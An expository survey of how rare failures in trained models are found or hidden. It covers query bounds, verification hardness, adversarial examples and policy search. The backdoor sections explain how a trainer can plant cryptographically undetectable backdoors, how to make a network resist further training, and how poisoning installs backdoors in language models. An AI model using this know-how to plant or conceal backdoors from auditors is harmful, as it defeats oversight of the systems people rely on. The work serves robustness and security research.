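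For a service that answers a billion requests a day, the bound from a million tests without a failure still allows up to 3,000 failures a day, even if nobody is attacking the service. The bound applies only to the distribution the tests were drawn from, and it never reaches zero.

### Closing in on a boundary

*Bisection*, the halving method that locates ties between scores, needs only a classifier's labels, so an attacker can use it without access to the weights. An attacker who starts with two differently labeled inputs can use 50 queries to find another such pair only 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, of the original distance apart. On a line segment with one boundary point, uniform random sampling would need on the order of 10¹⁵ draws to get that close to the boundary.

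Bisection doesn't always find a failure, because the label should change somewhere between a cat and a dog. It helps an attacker when the policy fails at the boundary, or when the boundary is closer to the input *a* than it should be.

### A point that nothing leads to

Suppose a policy fails at a single input x*, drawn uniformly at random from [0,1], and returns 0 everywhere else. Every query returns 0 until one hits x*, so the results cannot guide the search, and a searcher could choose all the queries in advance without doing worse. That list is countable, so with probability one it omits x*. Bisection cannot start because it needs two inputs with different outputs, and gradient-based search has no direction to follow because the slope is zero at every input except x*.

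On a computer the search is finite but can still be infeasible. If x* is one of the 2¹²⁸ strings of 128 bits, finding it takes about 2¹²⁷ queries on average, or about 5 × 10¹⁸ years at a trillion queries a second.

A failure at x = 1/2 is just as isolated, but people try 1/2 early because it is a simple number. If the policy's code compares the input with x* directly, anyone who can read the code can find x*. How easily someone can find a failure therefore depends on whether other inputs lead to it and whether the searcher can guess or read its description.

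Failures with positive probability can also be easy or hard to find. Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly from a 20-dimensional box, with each coordinate between 0 and 1, and harm is 1 − |x − c|² for some point c inside the box. If failure means harm above 1 − 10⁻⁶, the failing inputs form a ball of radius 0.001 around c, with probability below 10⁻⁶⁰. But at any input other than c, the gradient of harm points toward c, and a step of half the gradient's length reaches it.

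| Failure set | Probability under random testing | Deliberate search |
|---|---|---|
| boundary point between two labels on a line | 0 | 50 queries get within 2⁻⁵⁰ of the starting distance |
| one secret real number | 0 | almost surely never succeeds |
| small ball at the top of a smooth hill | below 10⁻⁶⁰ | one gradient step |
| one secret string of 128 bits | 2⁻¹²⁸ | about 2¹²⁷ queries |

Random sampling takes about 1/p draws on average to hit a failure set of probability p, so it finds large failure sets quickly. But a small probability alone does not show that a failure is hard to find.

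### How many queries an attack needs

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies an attacker who can submit inputs to a classifier and see the labels it assigns. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training data. After the queries, the attacker chooses a rule that moves each input by at most ε. The *query complexity* is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker achieve at least half the highest possible adversarial risk, with probability at least 99 per cent over the training data.

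They obtain a lower bound by counting. There are at most 2^q possible sequences of answers to q yes-or-no queries, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Suppose each fixed rule works against at most a fraction s of the classifiers that training might produce. All the rules together then work against at most a fraction 2^q·s, so an attacker who succeeds 99 per cent of the time needs

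q ≥ log₂(0.99/s).

If s is one in a million, the bound is 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe it in terms of the entropy of the decision boundary. An attacker needs more queries when training can produce more varied boundaries.

In one of Głuch and Urbanke's examples, the data lie on two parallel line segments of length m in the plane, one for each class. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest of 2m training points. Each part of its boundary depends only on nearby training points, so querying the classifier near one part gives little information about the rest. Głuch and Urbanke prove that an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to m to come close to the best possible attack. If the classifier's boundary is instead a straight line, an attacker can locate it by using two bisections to find two points on it, and the number of queries does not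 grow with m. Both boundaries have zero area, so area cannot explain why one takes more queries to attack.

Głuch and Urbanke also discuss an earlier experiment in which a network learned to separate two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. Its estimated error rate was 10⁻²⁰, so a tester would need about 10²⁰ random inputs to see one mistake. Yet about half of all inputs were within a distance of about 0.18 of a mistake. The network's boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about d² numbers to describe in d dimensions. They therefore expect that an attack could succeed with a number of queries proportional to d², where d² is 250,000 in this experiment. For a simplified model of the network's mistakes, they prove that the number of queries an attacker needs is at least proportional to d.

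Greater accuracy alone gives only slight protection against attacks. Suppose a learner's error rate is at most δ and the best attack would raise it to at least η. Suppose also that, for each input within reach of the data, training has a probability of at most Cδ of producing a classifier that mislabels it. Głuch and Urbanke prove that an attack then needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. With δ = 10⁻²⁰, η = 1/2 and C = 1, this minimum is only 64 queries.

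Adding randomness to a classifier can raise the number of queries an attacker needs to find a failure. Głuch and Urbanke describe a defence that works with any classifier and at most doubles its error rate. However, it protects against k queries only for perturbations up to about 1/(k√d) of the distance between the classes, where d is the number of input dimensions. For 1,000 queries on 784-pixel images, that is about 1/28,000 of the distance, ignoring constant factors.

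These bounds do not apply to someone who has the network's weights. With unlimited computing power, that person could work out the best attack without any queries.

### Deciding whether a network can fail

Someone who has a ReLU network's weights can try to compute whether the network fails anywhere in a given region of inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced a solver for such questions and proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that it is in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, though nobody knows whether such a method exists.

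As in Yao's hardness proof, the difficulty comes from encoding logical formulas. In the problem called 3-SAT, a formula consists of m clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes all of them true. A network that encodes it has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable:

1. For the clause above, the network computes min(1, a + b + (1 − c)). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false.
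2. It adds up these values for all clauses and subtracts m·min(x, 1 − x) for each input x. With this penalty, rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the total.
3. The network fails if the total exceeds m − 1/2.

Rectifiers can compute both kinds of minimum. When all inputs are 0 or 1, the total is the number of true clauses, so the network can fail only if some choice of inputs makes all m clauses true. A fast method for deciding whether such networks can fail would therefore solve 3-SAT.

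The total is continuous, so by the open-set theorem the failure set has probability zero only if it is empty. For these networks, deciding whether failures have probability zero is therefore exactly as hard as deciding whether any exist.

A single failing input proves that a network can fail, and anyone can check it by running the network on that input. Nobody knows a general way to give an equally short proof that a network never fails.

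This result implies that no fast method can check every network, unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly. It does not show that the networks people train are hard to check, or that failures in them are hard to find. Yao infers from a similar result that checking a powerful AI system could take longer than the age of the universe, but that would have to be shown for the particular system.

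Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to analyse prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. These networks were ten times larger than those that earlier methods could analyse. Once the solver fixes which rectifiers are on, the network is linear and the question is easy, but 300 rectifiers have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off combinations. Reluplex temporarily allows a rectifier's input and output to be inconsistent, then repairs them. It splits a rectifier into its two cases only when it has to, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which describes the method, notes that splitting is often unnecessary.

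NP-completeness also does not show that the time needed must grow exponentially. For that, researchers relied on the *exponential time hypothesis*, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. OpenAI independently proved a similar result. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that many other hardness results assumed the hypothesis. We can also no longer argue that checking a network must take exponential time because 3-SAT does.

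In practice, the new algorithms do not make checking faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Failures that only a key holder can find

To hide a failure on purpose, a person must be able to generate problems that are typically hard for everyone else, together with their solutions. A problem that is hard only in its worst cases is not enough. Cryptography depends on this ability. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their product on an ordinary computer.

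Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that if one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can alter any classifier so that:

- with a secret key, the trainer can slightly change any input to get whatever label they want;
- without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

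Here an algorithm is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than a power of the key's length. Such an algorithm might still guess right, but its chance of success shrinks faster than any inverse power of that length. The second property holds even if the searcher can read all the weights, although the weights may reveal that there is a backdoor. Seeing other people's backdoored inputs does not help the searcher make new ones. If the original classifier had no adversarial inputs, the altered one has a failing input near every input, and nobody without the key can efficiently find any of them.

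Random tests would not find these failures either. In a simplified version of the construction, a given input sets off the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of a randomly chosen key. With n = 2,048, this is below 10⁻⁶¹⁶. These failures are still more probable than a tie between two labels, which has probability zero, but they are far harder to find.

Further training does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer, so that it still computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it. However, a user may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it, for example by self-correction.

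Their other constructions also hide the existence of the backdoor. They apply to networks with one hidden layer whose first weights are random. No efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored network from one without a backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. For networks with cosine activations, the proof assumes that certain problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. For ReLU networks, it assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting a direction in which random data vary unusually much, when that direction involves only a few coordinates.

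In these constructions, the trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who checks only that the trainer ran the right program on the right data would miss the backdoor. The client would also have to supply the random numbers or verify how the trainer generated them.

The result limits any efficient method for certifying robustness. Suppose the honest training algorithm always produces a network without adversarial inputs. An efficient method cannot tell these networks from backdoored ones, so it would certify both about equally often. A method that never certifies a network with adversarial inputs must therefore reject nearly all the honestly trained ones too. This applies only to training algorithms for which such a backdoor exists. An engineer can still train networks in a way that makes them easier to certify.

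### Who else can find the failures?

An undetectable backdoor may still lead to failures that people without its key can find. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the cosine networks, an efficient searcher without the key can find adversarial inputs even stronger than the ones the key provides. That construction therefore hides the tampering but gives the key holder no special power to cause failures.

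Bogdanov and colleagues construct backdoors that give the key holder such power in networks with many layers. The first layer must multiply the input, a list of n whole numbers, by a fixed random matrix that compresses it to m numbers. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The key holder can then turn any input into a different one that produces almost the same output, which matters for a system that has to tell inputs apart. With the usual adversarial input, by contrast, a small change to the input produces a large change in the output.

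If standard lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close as those the key holder can find. The key holder's advantage grows exponentially with n/m, where n is the number of values entering the network's first layer and m is the number leaving it. Even a detector with unlimited computing power can do little better than chance at telling whether a network has a backdoor, with an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, or 0.1 if the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100. Someone with unlimited computing power could still find the key by trying every possibility.

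Networks of this type contain such pairs of inputs even if nobody planted them, and no efficient algorithm can find these failures either.

These results are hard to extend to the networks people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proofs from 2022 compare the weights with a known random distribution, which a developer does not have for a model that has already been trained. In 2024, other researchers extended undetectable backdoors to a class of deeper networks and language models. They used *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the networks without backdoors in that work have to contain scrambled programs.

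All these results also depend on unproved assumptions. If every problem in NP could be solved in polynomial time, one-way functions would not exist. Refuting the exponential time hypothesis would not by itself rule them out, because a one-way function only has to resist polynomial-time algorithms.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure. But CIRG, a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, says in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure. Other results in Anthropic's report strengthened the theoretical case for the security of these unstructured lattices. Goldwasser and colleagues assume only that problems about arbitrary lattices are hard, so the attack does not undermine their theorem.

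An attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that a network learns entirely from the labels of such examples. The attacker can install a backdoor this way only if training can teach the network which inputs should trigger it, and in that case a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn which inputs those are.

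Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem. But the argument assumes that the defender already has representative inputs that set off the backdoor, and the defender still has to find these if they are rare enough.

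## How much of the input space fails in measured image classifiers

Ordinary image classifiers have failures close to nearly every input, even without a planted backdoor, and people can find them without a key. Since 2013, researchers have disputed whether these failures are scattered points, like the rational numbers, or regions of the input space. Measurements suggest they are regions, which can be close to most images even if their volume is tiny.

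### The comparison with the rational numbers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a chosen wrong label. Because finding the exact minimum is generally too hard, they used an optimiser that balances the size of the change against the network's loss on the wrong label. They compared these changes with random noise on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives two networks' error rates on altered training images. Neither network made mistakes on the unaltered images.

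| Change to the images | Typical change per pixel | Error, 100 neurons per hidden layer | Error, 200 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| found by search | about 0.06 | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 5% | 4.3% |

Noise about five times as large as the change found by search caused few mistakes. Noise of size 1 left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51 per cent.

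The changes found by search also caused errors in other networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the data, made adversarial inputs for one, and enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel. The other network mislabelled 43 per cent of the resulting images, but only 2.7 per cent of images with random noise of the same size.

In "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013), Szegedy et al. found it puzzling that a network with a test error below 2 per cent could have an adversarial input near every image they tried. They suggested, as a possible explanation, that such inputs have extremely low probability but are "dense (much like the rational numbers)". They did not know how often adversarial inputs occur.

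### Broad regions instead of scattered points

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued in reply that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average size m. Raising each pixel by ε where its weight is positive, and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative, raises the score by εmn. If each pixel is instead raised or lowered by ε at random, most of the changes cancel. With weights of equal size, the score then typically changes by only εm√n, which is 28 times smaller for 784 pixels.

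To apply this idea to a network, they compute the gradient of the loss J with respect to the pixels and add

η = ε · sign(∇J)

to the image. This *fast gradient sign method* needs only one gradient. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it gave a network an error rate of 89.4 per cent, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 per cent. People can still read digits altered by this much.

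Goodfellow and colleagues then scanned along the gradient-sign direction from an image of a 4, varying ε and recording the network's score for each digit. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. If adversarial inputs were scattered among other inputs as the rationals are among the reals, the label should have kept switching along the line. They concluded that the direction of a change matters more than the exact point reached. This would also explain why the same adversarial input can be misclassified by several networks, since networks trained for the same task learn similar weights.

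Control networks trained on images with random noise still mislabelled most gradient-sign inputs. Their error was 86.2 per cent when the noise randomly added or subtracted ε at each pixel, and 90.4 per cent when each change was drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Training on gradient-sign inputs instead reduced the error from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Random noise has an average effect of zero in any particular direction, so training on it rarely exposes the network to the changes an attacker would use.

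### From one mistake to a region

The scan covers a single line from one image, so by itself it does not show that the mistakes fill any volume. But the network is continuous, so if a wrong label scores strictly higher than the right one at some input, the network also makes mistakes throughout a small ball around it, unless the right label changes at that input.

The 2013 paper gives figures for estimating the size of the ball. Szegedy and colleagues calculated limits on how much each layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, can stretch the distance between two inputs. The product of these limits is about 790,000, leaving out the normalisation layers, which would add a constant factor. If a wrong label's score leads by one point at some input, that label must therefore still lead at every input within a distance of about 9 × 10⁻⁷. In a space with about 150,000 coordinates, a ball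 of that radius has a volume below 10 to the power of −1,000,000, which is more than zero but too small for any random test ever to hit. The actual regions may be larger, but researchers have to measure them to find out.

How much of the input space fails also depends on the measure and on what counts as failure. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an MNIST network 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, and it assigned more than 50 per cent confidence to some digit for 98.35 per cent of them. If the network should be unsure about noise, it fails on nearly the whole space under this measure. They also trained a network that passed this test on every noise image, but a single gradient-sign step from such an image could still fool it.

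### A boundary that lies close to the data

Tanay and Griffin accepted that a flat boundary can produce adversarial inputs but disputed that linearity explains them. As the number of pixels grows, a small change has a larger effect on the score, but the score grows too. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. The length of the change needed to fool the classifier on 99 per cent of test images grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the image, so the change was equally visible at both sizes.

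They argue that the important factor is how far the boundary tilts towards the data. They consider normally distributed data with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2 per cent of the data, but it reduces the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth. In their experiments with linear classifiers, strong tilts arose when *regularisation*, a penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting small details of its training data, was too weak.

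The two accounts differ on why the boundary is close, but in both, adversarial inputs lie in broad regions beyond it. In many dimensions, a random change is unlikely to point towards the boundary, so both also fit the 2013 noise results.

### How a tiny set can be close to most inputs

Suppose we add Gaussian noise of scale σ to each of the n coordinates of an image, and let μ be the probability that the result lies in the failure set. By the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, at least half of the noisy images lie within

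−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

of the failure set when μ is between 0 and 1/2. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Among all sets of probability μ, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) stays farthest from the other noisy images in this sense. Whether a noisy image is in the half-space depends only on its coordinate perpendicular to the boundary, so for the half-space to have probability μ, its boundary must be −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the original image. Half of the noisy images are on the side of the original nearer the half-space, so they are at most that far from it. This distance does not depend on the number of coordinates n, but the typical length of the noise is σ√n, or about 55σ for the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image.

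| Probability of failure under noise | Half of noisy images are at most this far from a failure | As a share of the noise's typical length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2.33σ | 4% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75σ | 9% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 9.26σ | 17% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 21.3σ | 38% |

If μ = 0, there is no such bound. The points with rational coordinates form a null set at distance zero from every input, but a single point at the original image is also a null set, and it is about 55σ from a typical noisy image. The inequality therefore explains how small sets of positive probability come close to most inputs, but it does not apply to null sets.

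The bound also applies to noisy images, not to the original. If a classifier were wrong at exactly the points more than about 59σ from the original, its error rate under noise, μ, would be around 10⁻⁶. A typical noisy image would be only about 3.4σ from a failure, while the original would be 59σ away. For a linear classifier that is right about the original, however, the distance from the original to the nearest mistake is exactly −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

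Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested how close real networks come to these predictions in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. For each image, they found the noise level σ at which a network mislabelled 1 per cent of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest mislabelled input using *projected gradient descent*, which takes many small gradient steps and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. For most images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the distance to the nearest error they found was close to the linear prediction of 2.33σ. For noisy images, all five networks they compared with the isoperimetric bound came close to it.

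This is strong evidence against finely scattered mistakes, which would lie much closer to typical noisy images than a half-space of the same probability does. But an attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest mistake, because it might miss a closer one. In one example, 0.1 per cent of noisy copies of a panda photograph received the label "miniature poodle". The linear prediction for the distance to the nearest such mistake was 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found a mistake at 0.024.

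### Two spheres with no errors in 20 million tests

For photographs, nobody knows the exact distribution of inputs or the correct label of every possible image. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided both problems by using the two concentric spheres that Głuch and Urbanke discuss, which have radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points. It made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, so its error rate on the inner sphere is below about 3 × 10⁻⁷, at 95 per cent confidence.

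Yet projected gradient descent found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The search stayed on the sphere, so these misclassified points are valid inputs with a known label. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that, for any network, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is now the error rate on the inner sphere. At an error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, this bound is about 0.22, not much more than the measured 0.18. An average distance of 0.3, the gap between the spheres, would require an error rate of about 10⁻¹¹ or less.

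Głuch and Urbanke's figure of 10⁻²⁰ for the error rate belongs to a simpler network, which places an input on the inner sphere when

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1,

where the z's are the input's coordinates after a rotation. It makes no mistakes if every α lies between 1/1.69 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range. A random input spreads its length over all the coordinates, so the sum is close to the average coefficient and the errors cancel. But an input on the inner sphere that lies along a single axis with α = 1.1 gives a sum of 1.1, and the network mislabels it. The sum is continuous, so inputs near that axis fail too.

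After training on 50 million points, the same network had all 500 coefficients in the correct range, so it had no failures on either sphere even though the dimension was just as high. The theorem relates the distance to the error rate but does not imply that the error rate is above zero.

### Are adversarial inputs inevitable?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove limits that do not assume any errors on ordinary inputs. Images are points in a cube with pixel values from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier gives label c to at most half of the cube, and the probability density of class c never exceeds U. A random image from that class is then either misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of an input with another label, with probability at least

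1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

If ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube uniformly, U is 10, and the formula gives 99.7 per cent at ε = 1. A distance of 1 is short compared with the cube's diagonal, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images.

Real images are far more concentrated. If the images of one class use only half of each pixel's range, U is 2³⁰⁷² and the formula gives a positive guarantee only when ε is above about 18. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that highly concentrated classes can avoid the theorem's limit. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restates a similar limit for ever smaller average changes per pixel, but also requires the density to stay bounded as the dimension grows.

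The guarantee is also weak for the attacks researchers usually study, which change each pixel by at most 8/255. For a classifier that is always right, a tighter version of the theorem implies only that about 13 per cent of images in a class are vulnerable to such changes, even with ten classes that fill the cube.

Like Tanay and Griffin, Shafahi and colleagues conclude that dimension alone is not the cause. If each MNIST pixel becomes a b by b block of identical pixels, the best possible classifier can withstand changes b times as long, but these are just as visible as before. In their experiments, classifiers were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates and vary in more complicated ways, than on MNIST images enlarged to 3,136 pixels.

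To see how much vulnerability to small perturbations is unavoidable on real data, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, looked for failure sets that as few images as possible could be perturbed into. They covered dense clusters of images with boxes, treated everything outside the boxes as the failure set, and counted the test images within the allowed perturbation distance of it. The table compares these sets with adversarially trained networks from 2018.

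| Data and largest change per pixel | Failure set or network | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | constructed failure set | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | trained network | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | constructed failure set | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |

On MNIST, the network's error under attack was close to that of the constructed set, but on CIFAR-10 it was 24 percentage points higher. The geometry of the data and the ordinary error rate therefore do not fully explain the vulnerability measured on CIFAR-10. Mahloujifar and colleagues do not show that any training method could produce a classifier that fails exactly on the constructed set, so part of the gap might come from the difficulty of learning one.

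### Large random changes and small directed ones

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, repeated the comparison between noise and search on newer networks. For each image that a gradient-based attack could push over the boundary, they drew 2,000 random changes up to five or ten times as long as the successful attack. The last two columns give the share of these images for which at least one random change caused a mistake. For Fashion MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, each network distinguished two classes, and the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

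| Test images | Coordinates | Attack succeeds | Random, up to 5 times as long | Random, up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 53.01% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50 network) | 150,528 | 94.2% | not measured | 2.5% |

They explain this with a flat boundary at distance ε from an image. A random point within distance δ of the image lies across the boundary with probability at most

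½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For 3,072 coordinates, this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ when δ = 5ε and 10⁻⁷ when δ = 10ε.

The measured rates are much higher than this model predicts. With a probability of 10⁻⁷ per draw, 2,000 draws would find a mistake for at most about 0.02 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, but the measured figure is 40 per cent. One possible reason is that the attack missed the nearest part of the boundary. If the boundary were flat but only about 0.63 times as far away as the point the attack found, 2,000 draws at ten times the attack's length would find a mistake for about 40 per cent of images. The boundaries may also curve. The formula explains why random noise is inefficient, but it does not give reliable failure rates for real networks.

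The studies disagree about whether training on noise helps. Sutton and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy considerably without making networks much less vulnerable to attack, which agrees with the 2014 controls. Ford and colleagues found that it moved the nearest mistakes farther away on average, though adversarial training moved them more. Both findings can be true, because a longer average distance can still be within an attacker's reach.

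### Image robustness in 2026

RobustBench is a public ranking of classifiers built to withstand attacks. It tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in the ranking for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, published between 2018 and 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first. Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that it labelled about 74 per cent of test images correctly under attack, compared with 47 per cent for the adversarially trained network from 2018.

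Even the leading classifier therefore fails on about a quarter of these small photographs when an attacker can make changes people would barely notice. Progress since 2018 also supports the view that the data left room for improvement. Mahloujifar and colleagues constructed a failure set with an ordinary error of 5.94 per cent and an error under attack of 18.13 per cent. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a network from 2023 with a similar ordinary error, 6.31 per cent, but an error under attack of 36.11 per cent. The leading classifier's error under attack is closer to that of the constructed set, but still higher.

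A measured robust accuracy of 74 per cent is an upper limit on the true figure. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains that an image should count as robust only if no permitted change fools the network. Researchers cannot try every change, so they count an image as robust when their attacks fail. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends measuring accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes, but attacks can only estimate the accuracy at each size.

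Some published defences stopped standard attacks without removing the mistakes. They made gradients vanish, so the attacks had no direction to follow. Ford and colleagues examined several of these defences and found that the networks were no more accurate under Gaussian noise than undefended ones, so a simple noise test would have raised doubts about the defences.

If a classifier's scores are continuous and an attack makes the wrong label win by a clear margin, the failure set has positive volume. But no number of failed attacks can rule out a failure set with zero volume, such as a single image for which someone has added a special rule. An engineer could exclude such a rule by reading the code and proving that the label always comes from continuous scores.

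## Experiments that search for failures in trained policies

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer to one input, a policy that drives a car or plays a board game acts hundreds of times in a row, and each action affects which states come next. Researchers have used three methods to find failures in policies that seldom fail in ordinary use: choosing the starting conditions, controlling the surroundings, and playing the opponent.

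### Driving and standing in simulation

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested two kinds of policy in simulation. One had to drive a car around randomly generated tracks without hitting a wall. The other had to keep a humanoid body from falling after it started in a random pose. The searcher could choose the track or pose and see whether the run failed, but could not control any other randomness.

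Failures were so rare that a search program had little to learn from. After 300,000 training runs, the humanoid policy failed about once in 110,000 runs. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict failure, using records from earlier in the policy's training, when it failed more often. Their search draws many starting conditions at random, runs the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until a run fails. The table gives the average number of runs needed to find one failure. Each figure is the median over five trained policies, with the range in brackets.

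| Policy | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |
| humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Even a test of 300,000 random runs, as many as were used in training, would find no failures about 6.5 per cent of the time.

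The same predictor helps to estimate how often a policy fails through *importance sampling*, in which the tester draws risky starts more often than they naturally occur and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose one start in 1,000 is icy, a tenth of icy runs fail, and no other runs do. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester who makes half the starts icy sees failures in 5 per cent of runs, and counts each one as 1/500 of a failure because icy starts are 500 times too common in the test. The weighted average is still 1 in 10,000, but measuring it takes far fewer runs.

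Let p(x) be the natural density of start x, q(x) the density used for testing, and f(x) the probability of failure from x. A failed run counts as p(x)/q(x), so the average square of a run's contribution is the integral of p²f/q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is smallest when q is proportional to p√f. Uesato and colleagues substituted their predictor for the unknown f. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95 per cent of the time, they needed 15,000 humanoid runs instead of 510,000, and 750 driving runs instead of 11,000. But if the predicted probability is too low for some kind of failure, the test seldom includes it and the estimate will usually be too low.

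Random testing also made it hard to choose between policies. Of 50 versions of the humanoid policy, 36 had not failed once by the end of random testing, so a developer could not have ranked those 36. The version chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

### A Go program that loses to a weak player

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate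 that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It began with random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones.

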